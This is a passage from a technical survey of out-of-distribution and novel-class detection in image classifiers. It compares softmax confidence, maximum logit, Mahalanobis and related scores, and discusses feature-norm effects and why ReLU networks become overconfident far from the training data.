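The maximum logit was slightly worse than softmax confidence at separating novel-class images from correctly classified ones. Its advantage came from ranking misclassified ID images as more familiar. At 76% accuracy, the change for correctly classified images would lower the overall AUROC by about 0.005, and the change for misclassified images would raise it by about 0.017.

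A photograph that fits two dog breeds equally well falls in an overlap between known classes. We would expect it to have low softmax confidence but a high maximum logit, so a detector that uses the maximum logit would accept it as in-distribution even if the classifier picks the wrong breed.

Whether that is an improvement depends on the user. Someone searching for new species would want the detector to accept the photograph, since it shows a familiar breed with the wrong label, but someone trying to block wrong answers would want it rejected along with the novel images. When Yang and colleagues counted both misclassified ID images and novel-class images as failures, softmax confidence was the best of the nine scores they tested on ImageNet-OOD, with an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.841 for the maximum logit, 0.831 for energy and 0.550 for kNN.

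Changes in appearance complicate the choice further. When Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, the classifier's confidence fell only from 1.00 to 0.98. ViM had ranked the original photograph as more familiar than practically every ImageNet-OOD image, but it ranked the zoomed version above only 61.6% of them. Thresholds that rejected 75% of ImageNet-OOD images also rejected about 18% of correctly classified ImageNet photographs, whether they were set on softmax confidence or the maximum logit. Among correctly classified drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the known classes, they rejected 41.9% with softmax confidence and 58.7% with the maximum logit.

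Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier test OOD detection separately from the detection of ID errors, comparing OOD images only with correctly classified ID images. Scores based on softmax probabilities were best at finding ID errors on both kinds of network, even though residual and reconstruction scores did well at detecting OOD images on the transformers.

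## Novel inputs near the origin of the feature space

In many image classifiers, novel inputs have shorter feature vectors than ID inputs, so they gather near the origin rather than beyond the known classes. Logit-based scores tend to catch these inputs, but the Mahalanobis distance can miss them entirely. In some newer networks, novel inputs don't have short feature vectors.

### Shorter features and a crowded centre

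Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, trained a small convolutional network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and tracked the average length $\lVert z\rVert$ of its features for test images from all ten. At the start of training, features of the six known and four novel classes had similar lengths. During training, the features of the known classes grew much longer than those of the novel classes, and length alone was a good detection score.

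Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, trained a DenseNet on a similar six-class split and mapped its features to two dimensions with UMAP, a method related to t-SNE. The known classes formed six clusters around the edge, and most novel images lay in the middle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also found that OOD features concentrate around a single point. Their detector measures the distance from that point and classifies inputs far from it as ID. If the point lies near the overall mean of the ID features, a detector that fits a single Gaussian to those features classifies inputs the opposite way, as at point C of the worked example.

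The centre of the ID features and the origin are different points. Many networks end their encoder with a ReLU, which replaces negative activations with zero, so the origin is a corner of the occupied space and the mean of the ID features lies some way from it. A plot with novel inputs in the middle therefore doesn't show that their feature vectors are short. Establishing that requires measuring their lengths.

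*DAVIS* (2026) reports that ID inputs had higher average and maximum activations than OOD inputs in most feature dimensions. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) found longer feature vectors for ID images on CIFAR-10 and on a dataset of bird species. They measured the lengths after training an extra layer that reduced the features to two dimensions, which leaves a network few ways to represent uncertainty other than a short vector.

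### How cross-entropy training lengthens familiar features

Vaze and colleagues trace the difference in length to the loss. For a training input of class $y$ and a head without biases, the cross-entropy loss is

$$L=-w_y\cdot z+\log\sum_j e^{w_j\cdot z}$$

The effect of length becomes clear if we multiply $z$ by a factor $s$ and leave its direction alone. At $s=1$ the loss changes at the rate

$$\frac{dL}{ds}=\sum_j p_j\,\ell_j-\ell_y$$

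so lengthening the vector lowers the loss whenever the true class has a higher logit than the probability-weighted average. This always holds for a correctly classified input, unless all its logits are equal. With two classes and a lead of 2 for the correct one, the loss is 0.127, and doubling the length reduces it to 0.018. If the wrong class leads by 2, doubling the length raises the loss from 2.13 to 4.02, while shrinking the vector to zero lowers it to 0.69.

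The loss on an ambiguous group of images is lowest at an intermediate feature length. Suppose a network gives the same features to many training images, of which a fraction $q$ belong to class 1 and the rest to class 2. Their average loss is lowest when the class 1 logit exceeds the class 2 logit by $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. This difference is 1.10 if three quarters of the images belong to class 1, and 4.60 if 99% do. In a fixed direction, the difference is proportional to feature length, so features should be about four times as long for the 99% group as for the 75% group.

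The argument is strongest in two dimensions. When Vaze and colleagues gave their network a two-dimensional feature layer, the weight vectors of the six classes pointed outwards all around the origin. That network can lower every wrong logit of an uncertain image only by shortening the image's feature vector. The usual version of the network has a 128-dimensional feature layer, and six weight vectors can span at most six of those dimensions. An uncertain image could therefore have a long feature vector in the other 122 dimensions and still have logits of zero. The novel classes had shorter features in this network too, but the loss doesn't explain why their features were also small in the remaining dimensions.

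The explanation has a second gap. The loss acts only on training images, so the explanation also assumes that the network treats novel images like its uncertain training images. The network often seems to do this, but it did not in Li and colleagues' experiment, where the features of dogs almost entirely overlapped those of cats. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) adds that unrecognizable images and adversarial inputs can also activate a network's features strongly. Its detector measures feature length in an earlier block of the network, choosing the block where the features of ID images are longest relative to those of artificial OOD images made from them.

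Park, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Open-Set Recognition by Jacobian Norm of Representation*, give a different account of why training on known classes separates novel inputs from them. Training draws images of the same class together, which makes their features respond less to small changes in the images. It also pushes the classes apart, which makes the features change faster somewhere between them, where novel inputs may lie. This could explain why the features of novel inputs end up away from the class clusters, but it doesn't predict that they will be near the origin.

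If training lengthens the feature vectors of familiar inputs, better-trained classifiers should be better at detection. Vaze and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between classification accuracy and AUROC on small benchmarks. On Tiny ImageNet, longer training, stronger data augmentation and other standard improvements raised accuracy from 64.3% to 84.2% and the AUROC of the maximum logit from 0.696 to 0.830. These changes improve the features in many ways, so the gain can't be attributed to length alone. Among Krumpl and colleagues' 56 ImageNet networks, however, detection got slightly worse as accuracy rose beyond that of the standard network.

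### What softmax discards

At the origin, every logit equals its bias. If the biases are zero, the maximum softmax probability is $1/K$, its lowest possible value, and the maximum logit is zero, so both scores catch an input there. The scores differ on inputs that are close to the origin but not at it.

For example, a three-class classifier might give a known image logits of 10, 8 and −18, because it resembles two of the classes, and a novel image with a shorter feature vector logits of 4, −2 and −2. The softmax confidence is 0.881 for the known image and 0.995 for the novel one, so the novel image is ranked as more familiar. Ranking by maximum logit reverses the order, since the known image scores 10 and the novel image scores 4.

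Softmax retains some information about the length of the feature vector, although Vaze and colleagues write that it cancels length out. Halving the known image's feature vector would reduce its confidence from 0.881 to 0.731. If the biases are zero, softmax confidence and the maximum logit both rise with length in any one direction. But confidence also depends heavily on the gap between the two highest logits, which can outweigh a large difference in length between two inputs.

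In Dietterich and Guyer's networks, the head's weights from each feature to the different classes summed almost exactly to zero. With small biases, the logits of any input then average about zero, so the maximum logit measures how far the top class is above the average class, not how far it is above the next-highest classes.

Switching from softmax confidence to the maximum logit raised Vaze and colleagues' AUROC from 0.901 to 0.936 on the six-class CIFAR-10 benchmark, but only from 0.827 to 0.830 on Tiny ImageNet. With a less thoroughly trained Tiny ImageNet network, the switch improved AUROC from 0.689 to 0.696 but worsened a measure that also penalizes misclassified ID images, from 0.514 to 0.507. This fits the later finding on ImageNet-OOD that much of the maximum logit's advantage comes from accepting ID images that the classifier gets wrong.

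The maximum logit's advantage over softmax confidence also doesn't carry over reliably to transformers. In tests by Janiak and colleagues, the maximum logit missed fewer OOD images on only five of twelve vision transformers. With one pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, it missed 40.7% of OOD images, while softmax confidence missed 53.7%. With one pretrained using CLIP, the maximum logit missed 65.3% and softmax confidence missed 55.2%.

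### The familiarity hypothesis

A short feature vector could mean that many activations are slightly lower or that a few strong ones are missing. Dietterich and Guyer counted the features whose activation exceeded a threshold. At a threshold of 1, images of the known CIFAR-10 classes averaged about 10 active features, while images of novel classes averaged about 6. Images of known classes had more active features at every threshold except the very lowest.

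The difference fits the familiarity hypothesis, that the maximum logit mainly detects the absence of familiar features. If a feature responds to wheels, a photograph of a truck activates it and raises the "truck" logit. A photograph of an unknown animal activates fewer familiar features, so no class gets a high logit, even if nothing in the network responds specifically to that animal.

A logit could also be low because the novel object activates features with negative weights, which count as evidence against the predicted class. To separate these explanations, Dietterich and Guyer needed to know which features respond to the object rather than its background. They trained a classifier on eight object classes and held out seven others, using photographs from PASCAL VOC, a dataset that marks the outline of each object, and matching ImageNet images. They then blurred the object in each known-class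 photograph, leaving the background intact, and compared the activations before and after.

If $z_{ij}$ is the activation of feature $j$ for image $i$, and $\tilde z_{ij}$ is its value after blurring, the average effect over the $N_k$ images of class $k$ is

$$O_{jk}=\frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}(z_{ij}-\tilde z_{ij})$$

A value above 0.02 marks a presence feature, which responds to the object. A value below −0.02 marks an absence feature, which becomes more active when the object disappears. A feature of either type can have a positive or negative weight in the logit of class $k$. Under the familiarity hypothesis, a novel object should lower the logit through presence features with positive weights and absence features with negative weights.

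For the novel image with the lowest maximum logit, the contributions to the fall were as follows.

| Type of feature | Weight | Fall in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Positive | 6.232 |
| Absence | Negative | 1.114 |
| Presence | Negative | 0.130 |
| Absence | Positive | 0.050 |

*The fall is measured from the average contribution in known images of the predicted class.*

The fall in the score thus comes mostly from missing familiar features, and very little of it comes from active features that count against the class. Across all 857 novel images, presence features with positive weights explained nearly all the variation in the score. In the novel images that the detector scored as most familiar, these features were more active than in an average image of the known class.

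The blurring experiment supports the hypothesis for the maximum logit, but it can't rule out signs of novelty elsewhere in the feature vector. A feature with almost no weight in the predicted class's logit has almost no effect on the results in the table, however unusual its value. Blurring also leaves the object's outline intact, so the experiment may miss features that respond to shape.

### Known objects with missing features

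If detectors react to missing familiar features, they should also flag known objects that are partly hidden. Dietterich and Guyer used their blurred photographs as an extreme case of this. The maximum logit separated ordinary known images from novel ones with an AUROC of 0.671. When they blurred the known objects and left the novel ones sharp, the AUROC fell to 0.540 (95% confidence interval 0.509 to 0.571).

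An AUROC this close to chance means that the detector barely separates known objects with their details removed from unknown objects. A threshold low enough to accept most blurred objects would let most novel objects through as well. Heavy blur removes more than a typical obstruction does, so the drop should be smaller when, for example, a tree hides part of a car. The classifier may mislabel a blurred object, in which case rejecting it could still be useful.

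The opposite failure occurs when a novel input has familiar features, as with the cat beside an unknown animal or a novel class that shares many parts with a known one. *GHOST* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph of another kind of shark that a network classified as a hammerhead. The predicted class did not indicate the error, but many individual activations were far from their usual values for hammerheads.

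### Maximum logit against Mahalanobis

The Mahalanobis distance uses one covariance matrix for all classes, so a feature's importance doesn't depend on the predicted class. The maximum logit uses separate weights for each class. Dietterich and Guyer therefore predicted that the maximum logit would detect novel classes better, and tested this on five splits into known and novel classes.

| Split | Maximum logit | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis |
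|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 known classes | 0.883 | 0.878 | 0.597 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 known classes | 0.757 | 0.726 | 0.540 |
| ImageNette, 6 known classes | 0.814 | 0.784 | 0.454 |
| ImageNet, easy novel classes | 0.818 | 0.785 | 0.635 |
| ImageNet, hard novel classes | 0.732 | 0.718 | 0.515 |

*AUROC. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.*

Vaze and colleagues built the two ImageNet splits from classes outside the known ones, choosing distant classes in ImageNet's tree of categories for one split and close classes for the other. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) point out in *COSTARR* that more than 40% of the content of these splits overlaps with the known ImageNet classes. This overlap would probably lower the AUROC of any good detector, but it doesn't obviously favour the maximum logit.

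The gap is large on every split, yet the Mahalanobis score does well on many other benchmarks. One reason for its failures concerns the origin directly. The squared Mahalanobis distance from the zero vector to the mean of class $c$ is

$$\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$$

With 1,024 Gaussian features, an ID input has an average squared distance of 1,024 from its own class mean, since each direction contributes about 1. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs is about 1,100. If the squared distance from the origin to at least one class mean is below 1,100, the detector accepts the zero vector. In the two-dimensional example, the threshold was only 5.99, so the detector caught a point at the origin with a squared distance of 16.

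Müller and Hein confirmed the problem on SwinV2-B by rescaling the features of the novel images in NINCO. The Mahalanobis score caught all of the images when their features were twice as long, but missed all of them when the features were half as long or shrunk to the zero vector.

Plain black or single-coloured images can land near the origin and be missed even without rescaling, because they produce weak activations. Müller and Hein tested 17 sets of simple artificial images and counted a detector as failing on a set if it missed at least 10% of the images. The Mahalanobis score failed on 10 sets with SwinV2-B and on 14 with a CLIP-pretrained transformer. It failed on none after they divided each feature vector by its length, as in Mahalanobis++.

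### Dataset, training and normalization

For SwinV2-B, the ranking of the detectors depends on the OOD dataset. On the hard ImageNet split, the Mahalanobis score missed 81.4% of novel images and the maximum logit missed 52.6%, which agrees with Dietterich and Guyer. On iNaturalist, however, Mahalanobis missed 3.5% and the maximum logit missed 13.0%. Many of the benchmarks on which Mahalanobis does well use images from a different source, which may differ from the training data in style and content as well as class.

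The network matters just as much, even with the dataset held fixed. The following figures all come from NINCO.

| Network | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, first fine-tuning recipe | 45.4 | 31.3 | 35.7 |
| ViT-B/16, second fine-tuning recipe | 54.6 | 69.8 | 45.9 |
| SwinV2-B | 38.6 | 58.2 | 31.3 |
| ResNet-50, standard labels | 78.6 | 69.9 | 61.0 |
| ResNet-50, supervised contrastive training | 56.8 | 98.3 | 59.6 |
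| Average of 44 networks | 55.2 | 53.8 | 42.9 |

*Percentage of novel images missed when the detector accepts 95% of ID images, from Müller and Hein.*

The first two rows are transformers with the same architecture and pretraining. They differ only in how their developers fine-tuned them on ImageNet, but the Mahalanobis score missed more than twice as many images on the second. The results for the two ResNets also differ widely, although they share an architecture. Knowing whether a network is a transformer or a convolutional network is therefore not enough to predict how well the Mahalanobis score will work on it.

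The first ViT is the transformer whose features already fit the Gaussian model well, so dividing them by their length slightly increases the number of misses. Müller and Hein measure how far the classes' variances deviate from the pooled variance. On SwinV2-B, normalization lowers this measure from 0.26 to 0.12.

The results with normalization also weaken Dietterich and Guyer's explanation that the Mahalanobis score does poorly because it weights the features the same way for every class. Mahalanobis++ still uses one covariance matrix for all classes, yet it missed 12 percentage points fewer images than the maximum logit on average. The shared weighting therefore can't be the main problem on these networks. It may still matter on particular datasets, since Mahalanobis++ missed 62.0% of the hard ImageNet split on SwinV2-B, more than the maximum logit did.

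The improvement is less consistent on small images. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, Müller and Hein found that normalization reduced the average miss rate from 79.5% to 72.9% on a ResNet-18, but only from 76.6% to 74.5% on a ResNet-34. The maximum logit had miss rates of 79.9% and 75.3% on the same two networks. Nobody appears to have tested whether normalization would improve the near-chance Mahalanobis results on Dietterich and Guyer's networks.

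If novel inputs have shorter features, dividing each feature vector by its length removes a signal that could help detect them. It can also remove misleading variation. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) notes that a density model may treat a perfect photograph of a cat as novel only because the photograph's feature vector is unusually long. Normalizing the features substantially improved the paper's density model on far-OOD images.

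Janiak and colleagues make the amount of normalization adjustable. Dividing $z$ by $\lVert z\rVert^\beta$ changes its length to $\lVert z\rVert^{1-\beta}$. At $\beta=0$ nothing changes, at $\beta=1$ all lengths become equal, and above 1 the shortest features become the longest. They choose $\beta$ for each network from the geometry of its in-distribution features, which usually works better than fixing it at 0 or 1.

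### When novel features are longer

The small-norm finding doesn't hold for every network. Müller and Hein tested a range of ImageNet classifiers, with and without extra pretraining, and found that NINCO images often had larger feature norms than ImageNet images, while artificial noise images usually had smaller ones. They attribute the earlier results largely to simple networks and very long training.

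The PostMax detector divides the maximum logit by $\lVert z\rVert$, which should help if novel inputs have longer features, the opposite of the pattern Vaze and colleagues described. Rabinowitz and colleagues tested it in the *COSTARR* study with a measure that rewards a detector for accepting correctly classified known images and rejecting novel ones. On NINCO, dividing by length improved the maximum logit's result from 0.709 to 0.772 on a vision transformer but made almost no difference on a ResNet-50, where the two detectors scored 0.625 and 0.624.

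They see no consistent direction in the length of novel features. Even in Vaze and colleagues' two-dimensional plots, some known classes have shorter features than the novel images and others have longer ones. A single threshold on length would reject many images from the classes with short features. *GHOST* avoids the problem by recording the mean $\mu_{c,d}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{c,d}$ of every feature $d$ within each class $c$. Its score is the winning logit divided by the total deviation from the predicted class:

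$$S_{\text{GHOST}}(z)=\frac{\ell_{\hat c}}{\sum_d |z_d-\mu_{\hat c,d}|/\sigma_{\hat c,d}}$$

A feature vector that is much too short for its class raises the denominator, and so does one that is much too long.

Based on their tests on vision transformers, Krumpl and colleagues warn that many detectors may succeed because of the activation patterns of ResNets, on which researchers developed them, and may not transfer to other architectures.

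### Features that the predicted class ignores

*COSTARR* challenges the idea that detectors must rely on the absence of familiar features. Many of the weights in a class's logit are close to zero, so the features they multiply barely affect it. Rabinowitz and colleagues call this attenuation. For example, a feature that matters for recognizing boats may have almost no effect on the "dog" logit, so an input can activate that feature strongly and still be confidently classified as a dog.

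They illustrate this with one ImageNet class and Hiera-H, a large transformer. The average logit was 8.96 for 40 known images of the class and 8.14 for the novel NINCO images that the network most confidently assigned to it. The logits barely separated the two groups, but the two groups' full feature vectors looked clearly different, mainly in dimensions that have little weight in the class's logit.

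The COSTARR score keeps both versions of the features. For the predicted class $\hat c$, it joins the raw features $z$ to the weighted features $z\odot w_{\hat c}$, where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors element by element. It compares the resulting vector $v$ with its average $\bar v_{\hat c}$ over correctly classified training images of that class:

$$S_{\text{COSTARR}}(z)=\lambda\cdot\frac{1+\cos(v,\bar v_{\hat c})}{2}$$

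Here $\lambda$ is the maximum logit, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. In the example above, the known images had an average score of 0.647 and the novel ones 0.369.

The researchers also tested the parts of the score separately.

| Score | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXtV2-H | Hiera-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.625 | 0.735 | 0.706 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.664 | 0.754 | 0.760 |
| Similarity of weighted features | 0.365 | 0.772 | 0.807 |
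| Similarity of raw features | 0.681 | 0.773 | 0.809 |
| Similarity of both | 0.690 | 0.775 | 0.809 |
| COSTARR | 0.699 | 0.782 | 0.812 |

*Results on NINCO. The measure is the area under a curve that plots correctly classified and accepted known images against accepted novel images.*

COSTARR performs best on all three networks, and Rabinowitz and colleagues found its overall advantage statistically significant. But on the two newer networks, the weighted features alone do almost as well as the raw ones, even though the weighting suppresses the features COSTARR is meant to recover. Most of the gain over the maximum logit on these two networks seems to come from comparing the whole pattern of contributions with the class's usual pattern, rather than only adding the contributions up as the logit does.

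The raw features matter far more on the ResNet-50. But the three similarity scores also use similarity to determine the predicted class, so the 0.365 may partly reflect known images misclassified using the weighted features.

These results are compatible with the familiarity hypothesis as an account of how the maximum logit works. They count against Dietterich and Guyer's stronger conclusion that detecting missing familiarity is an inherent consequence of training without the novel classes. Garrepalli's oracle also counts against it, because it detected novel CIFAR-10 classes much better than the maximum logit did from the same kind of features. A network trained only on known classes can respond to a novel object in unusual ways, and a score that compares the full feature vector with the predicted class can detect some of that response.

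## Novel inputs far from every class

A long feature vector can point towards a known class and still lie far beyond that class's region, like point D in the worked example. Logit-based scores usually miss inputs in this position, while most distance-based scores catch them. Few natural photographs seem to land there.

### Lengthening a feature vector

Suppose we multiply a feature vector $z$ by a factor $s$ without changing its direction. The logit of class $c$ becomes $s\,w_c\cdot z+b_c$, and the softmax probability of class $k$ becomes

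$$p_k(sz)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq k}e^{-s(w_k-w_j)\cdot z-(b_k-b_j)}}$$

Let $k$ be the class with the largest $w_k\cdot z$. If no other class ties with it, every term in the sum shrinks to zero as $s$ grows, so $p_k$ tends to 1. The biases can change which class wins at small $s$, but they stay fixed while the rest of the logit grows.

If $m$ classes tie for the largest value, the differences between their logits don't change with $s$. With equal biases, each class's probability approaches $1/m$ as $s$ grows. A randomly chosen direction has zero probability of producing a tie as long as the classes have different weight vectors.

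The point $(0.5, 1)$ in the earlier two-class example lies in the gap, close to the boundary. Lengthening it has the following effect.

| Factor | Feature vector | Softmax confidence | Energy score | Squared distance to nearest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 1) | 0.731, caught | 0.81, caught | 13.25, caught |
| 4 | (2, 4) | 0.982, caught | 2.02, caught | 20, caught |
| 8 | (4, 8) | 0.9997 | 4.00 | 64, caught |
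| 20 | (10, 20) | 1.000 | 10.00 | 436, caught |

At a factor of 8, the point has the same logits as a class centre. At a factor of 20, its energy score is higher than that of almost any in-distribution (ID) input, so an energy detector ranks it as more strongly in-distribution than the training data.

As a feature vector $z$ lengthens in a fixed direction, the maximum logit and the energy score both grow without limit if the largest $w_c\cdot z$ is positive. It normally is in networks like Dietterich and Guyer's, whose logits average about zero. If every $w_c\cdot z$ were negative, lengthening $z$ would lower all the logits, and the energy score would flag the input even though softmax confidence would still tend to 1.

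Most distance scores, by contrast, increase as $s$ grows. If the longest training feature has length $R$, then $sz$ is at least $s\lVert z\rVert-R$ away from every training feature, so a nearest-neighbour detector with any fixed threshold rejects it once $s$ is large enough. The squared Mahalanobis distance grows roughly as $s^2$. Mahalanobis++ and other scores that ignore length can reject the point only if its direction is unusual.

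*Out-of-distribution Detection with Boundary Aware Learning* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues) reports that a digit classifier with a two-dimensional feature layer had high confidence across almost the whole feature plane.

### The theorem for ReLU networks

The scaling argument starts from a feature vector and leaves open whether any input produces such a long one. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that scaling up the input of a ReLU network also drives its confidence to 1. The proof goes as follows:

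1. A ReLU unit either passes its input on or outputs zero. As long as no unit switches between the two, the logits are an affine function of the input, $\ell(x)=Vx+a$. Convolutions, skip connections and average pooling preserve this property, and so does max pooling while the same inputs remain the largest.
2. A network has finitely many combinations of such settings. They divide the input space into finitely many convex regions with flat faces, each with its own $V$ and $a$.
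3. Move outwards from the origin along the ray $\alpha x$. A straight line can't leave a convex region and later return to it, so the ray eventually enters a region that it never leaves.
4. In that last region the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\,v_k\cdot x+a_k$, where $v_k$ is row $k$ of $V$. This has the same form as $s\,w_k\cdot z+b_k$, so the confidence tends to 1 unless two classes tie for the largest $v_k\cdot x$.

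The theorem requires that no region's $V$ has two identical rows. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition that a normally trained network would hardly violate unless its output were constant. Under this condition, ties occur only in a set of directions with zero volume, so the result holds for almost every $x$. The theorem also requires ReLU or similar piecewise linear activations, and inputs that can grow without limit.

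The features in the last region are also affine in $\alpha$. One logit's lead over the others can grow without limit only if the feature vector grows too, so these inputs end up far from every class in feature space. Dividing the logits by a temperature, as ODIN does, only delays the rise in confidence.

### Scaled noise, adversarial noise and photographs

Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. To test how far the effect carries over to images, Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of random noise until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for house numbers.

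They then clipped the scaled images to the valid pixel range. Each network still classified at least 98.7% of them with confidence above 95%. At a scaling factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the pixel values to the maximum, which leaves an almost white image with scattered specks. Such images are valid files, but a camera would rarely produce one.

Unscaled images gave a different result. The figures below are for the CIFAR-10 network.

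| Test images | Average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | – |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.850 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.856 |
| Classrooms (LSUN) | 0.738 | 0.872 |
| Smoothed noise | 0.825 | 0.827 |
| Adversarial noise | 1.000 | 0.035 |

Photographs from other datasets had lower average confidence than CIFAR-10 images. We would expect them to have higher confidence if most of them landed far out along the class directions. Hein and colleagues made the adversarial noise by searching near each noise image for a version with higher confidence, changing each pixel value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Nearly all of these images then ranked as more familiar than real ones by softmax score. The adversarial images could lie inside a class region or beyond one.

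*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) estimated how much such extrapolation hurts detection by comparing a softmax score with a density score from a Gaussian mixture fitted to the same features. The paper attributed the density score's advantage to OOD features that fall outside the data, in regions where the softmax is confident, and to ambiguity between known classes. It attributed the density score's remaining errors to OOD features that overlap with ID features.

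| Training data | Extrapolation and class ambiguity | Feature overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| House numbers | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Average | 4.2 | 7.4 |

*Shortfall from a perfect AUROC, in percentage points, for a ResNet-18. The OOD images for each network came from the other four datasets.*

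On average, overlap caused a larger loss than extrapolation, but extrapolation caused the larger loss on the two simple greyscale datasets. The first column overstates the effect of far positions because it includes sideways deviations and any other position that the density score catches and softmax misses. The second column is too high if the Gaussian mixture fits the features poorly. Both losses nearly vanished for networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on five other tasks, although the OOD images in that test were very different from the training data (satellite images against pets, for example).

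Pearce and colleagues argue that two-dimensional plots make positions far from every class look more common than they are. The most obvious way to create an outlier in two dimensions is to scale up a training point, but maximum brightness limits how far an image can be scaled. Convolutional filters also respond weakly to patterns they weren't trained to find, which tends to make OOD feature vectors shorter. To test this on a larger share of the input space, the researchers gave a digit classifier $2^{27}$ random black-and-white patterns of 9 by 9 pixels. The patterns with the highest confidence all had features resembling digits.

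In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that predictions often become less confident as images shift further from the training data. When they rotated digits or added noise to photographs, the outputs moved towards the best prediction a network could make without using its input. If the classes are equally common, that prediction gives each class the same probability. The features shrank in the later layers, so the biases determined most of the output.

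The trend held across eight datasets, but not for adversarial inputs. Kang and colleagues studied changes in appearance rather than novel classes, so their results are only indirect evidence about new kinds of object. The results are compatible with the theorem because it concerns inputs scaled up without limit, and rotating a digit does not change its brightness.

### Unlike the training images, but close to a class

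An input that looks nothing like the training data can still have features close to those of a known class. Vernekar and colleagues applied a Mahalanobis detector to a handwritten-digit classifier. Its FPR95 was 99.9% on Gaussian noise, 94.2% on pictures of clothing and 31.2% on handwritten letters. The detector missed far fewer letters than noise images, even though letters look much more like digits.

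The noise images were evidently no further from the nearest digit class, measured by the fitted covariance, than many real digits were. ODIN detected all of them, so they needn't have had the features of a typical digit. They may have had short feature vectors, which the Mahalanobis score can accept. Pearce and colleagues describe a closer match, in which a network trained on a few kinds of clothing confused digits with ankle boots.

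### Surrounding the classes with outliers

If ordinary training leaves the outer feature space open, one remedy is to train on outliers there. In *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) added a confidence loss that pushes outliers' softmax probabilities towards $1/K$. They argued that outliers close to the known classes would be the most useful, because their effect "might propagate to the entire out-of-distribution space".

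They illustrated this with two Gaussian classes in a square spanning −50 to 50 on each axis. When they trained with 100 outliers spread over the whole square, overconfident areas remained near the classes. When the 100 outliers came from a smaller square, spanning −20 to 20, the network was confident only around the classes. Images can't be sampled from a simple square like this, so they trained a generative network to produce outliers near the edge of the training data. This raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's detection rate for LSUN scenes from 14.0% to 39.1%.

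Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, objected that low confidence near the classes need not extend outwards. By Hein and colleagues' theorem, a ReLU network's confidence tends to 1 as inputs move away from the data in almost any direction, however low it is near the data. Preventing this would require the top classes to tie exactly in every region that extends to infinity, which the confidence loss doesn't enforce.

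Vernekar and colleagues proposed adding a reject class, an extra output trained to recognize outliers. Confidence still tends to 1 far from every class, but the winning class can be "reject". This requires only that the reject logit grow faster than the others in every outer region, which is easier to achieve than an exact tie between logits. They acknowledge that training on nearby outliers doesn't guarantee this faster growth.

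Their experiment also used two Gaussian classes and a square from −50 to 50, but placed the training outliers close around the classes. The network with the confidence loss was highly confident at many distant points, while the network with the reject class rejected the distant test points. When the training outliers covered the whole square, both methods worked. The difference from Lee and colleagues' result may therefore depend on how far the training outliers extended.

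The objection also applies at finite distances, since the confident points in the experiment lay inside the square. Lee and colleagues' own image results also show that low confidence can fail to spread from the training outliers to other novel inputs. Using house numbers as training outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier raised the share of house numbers caught from 13.7% to 99.8%, but the share of LSUN scenes caught fell from 14.0% to 10.5%. In the reverse experiment, a house-number classifier trained with CIFAR-10 images as outliers caught all the LSUN scenes. How far low confidence spreads evidently depends on which outliers the network was trained on.

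A generator may also leave parts of the edge uncovered. Vernekar and colleagues found that Lee and colleagues' method left gaps even in two dimensions. Their later method covers the edge better by generating outliers both on and off the manifold of the training images, and it adds a reject class. On the digit classifier, it missed none of the images drawn from a large sphere in pixel space, while the confidence-loss method missed 21.6%. But the sphere's radius was only the length of the longest training image, so the result is only weak evidence about inputs further out.

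Other methods look for outliers in different places:

- Sricharan and Srivastava (2018), in *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples*, train a generator to find inputs away from the data on which the classifier is confident, then train the classifier to be uncertain about them.
- Hein and colleagues lower the confidence on noise images and on the most confident inputs near them. For CIFAR-10, this raised the median scaling factor needed for 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3, but for CIFAR-100 it stayed at 9.9.
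- Pei and colleagues sample outliers directly in feature space, inside a box that just contains the ID features of each training batch. They add harder examples near the class regions and train a separate discriminator on both. Neither kind of example covers the space far beyond the box.

### Guarantees from the architecture

Some architectures give low-confidence predictions far from the training data. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of terms that shrink with distance from the training points. Hein and colleagues proved that the network's class probabilities all approach $1/K$ far away, where $K$ is the number of classes. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) adds Gaussian mixture densities to a neural classifier for the same purpose, because their values far from the data are easy to control.

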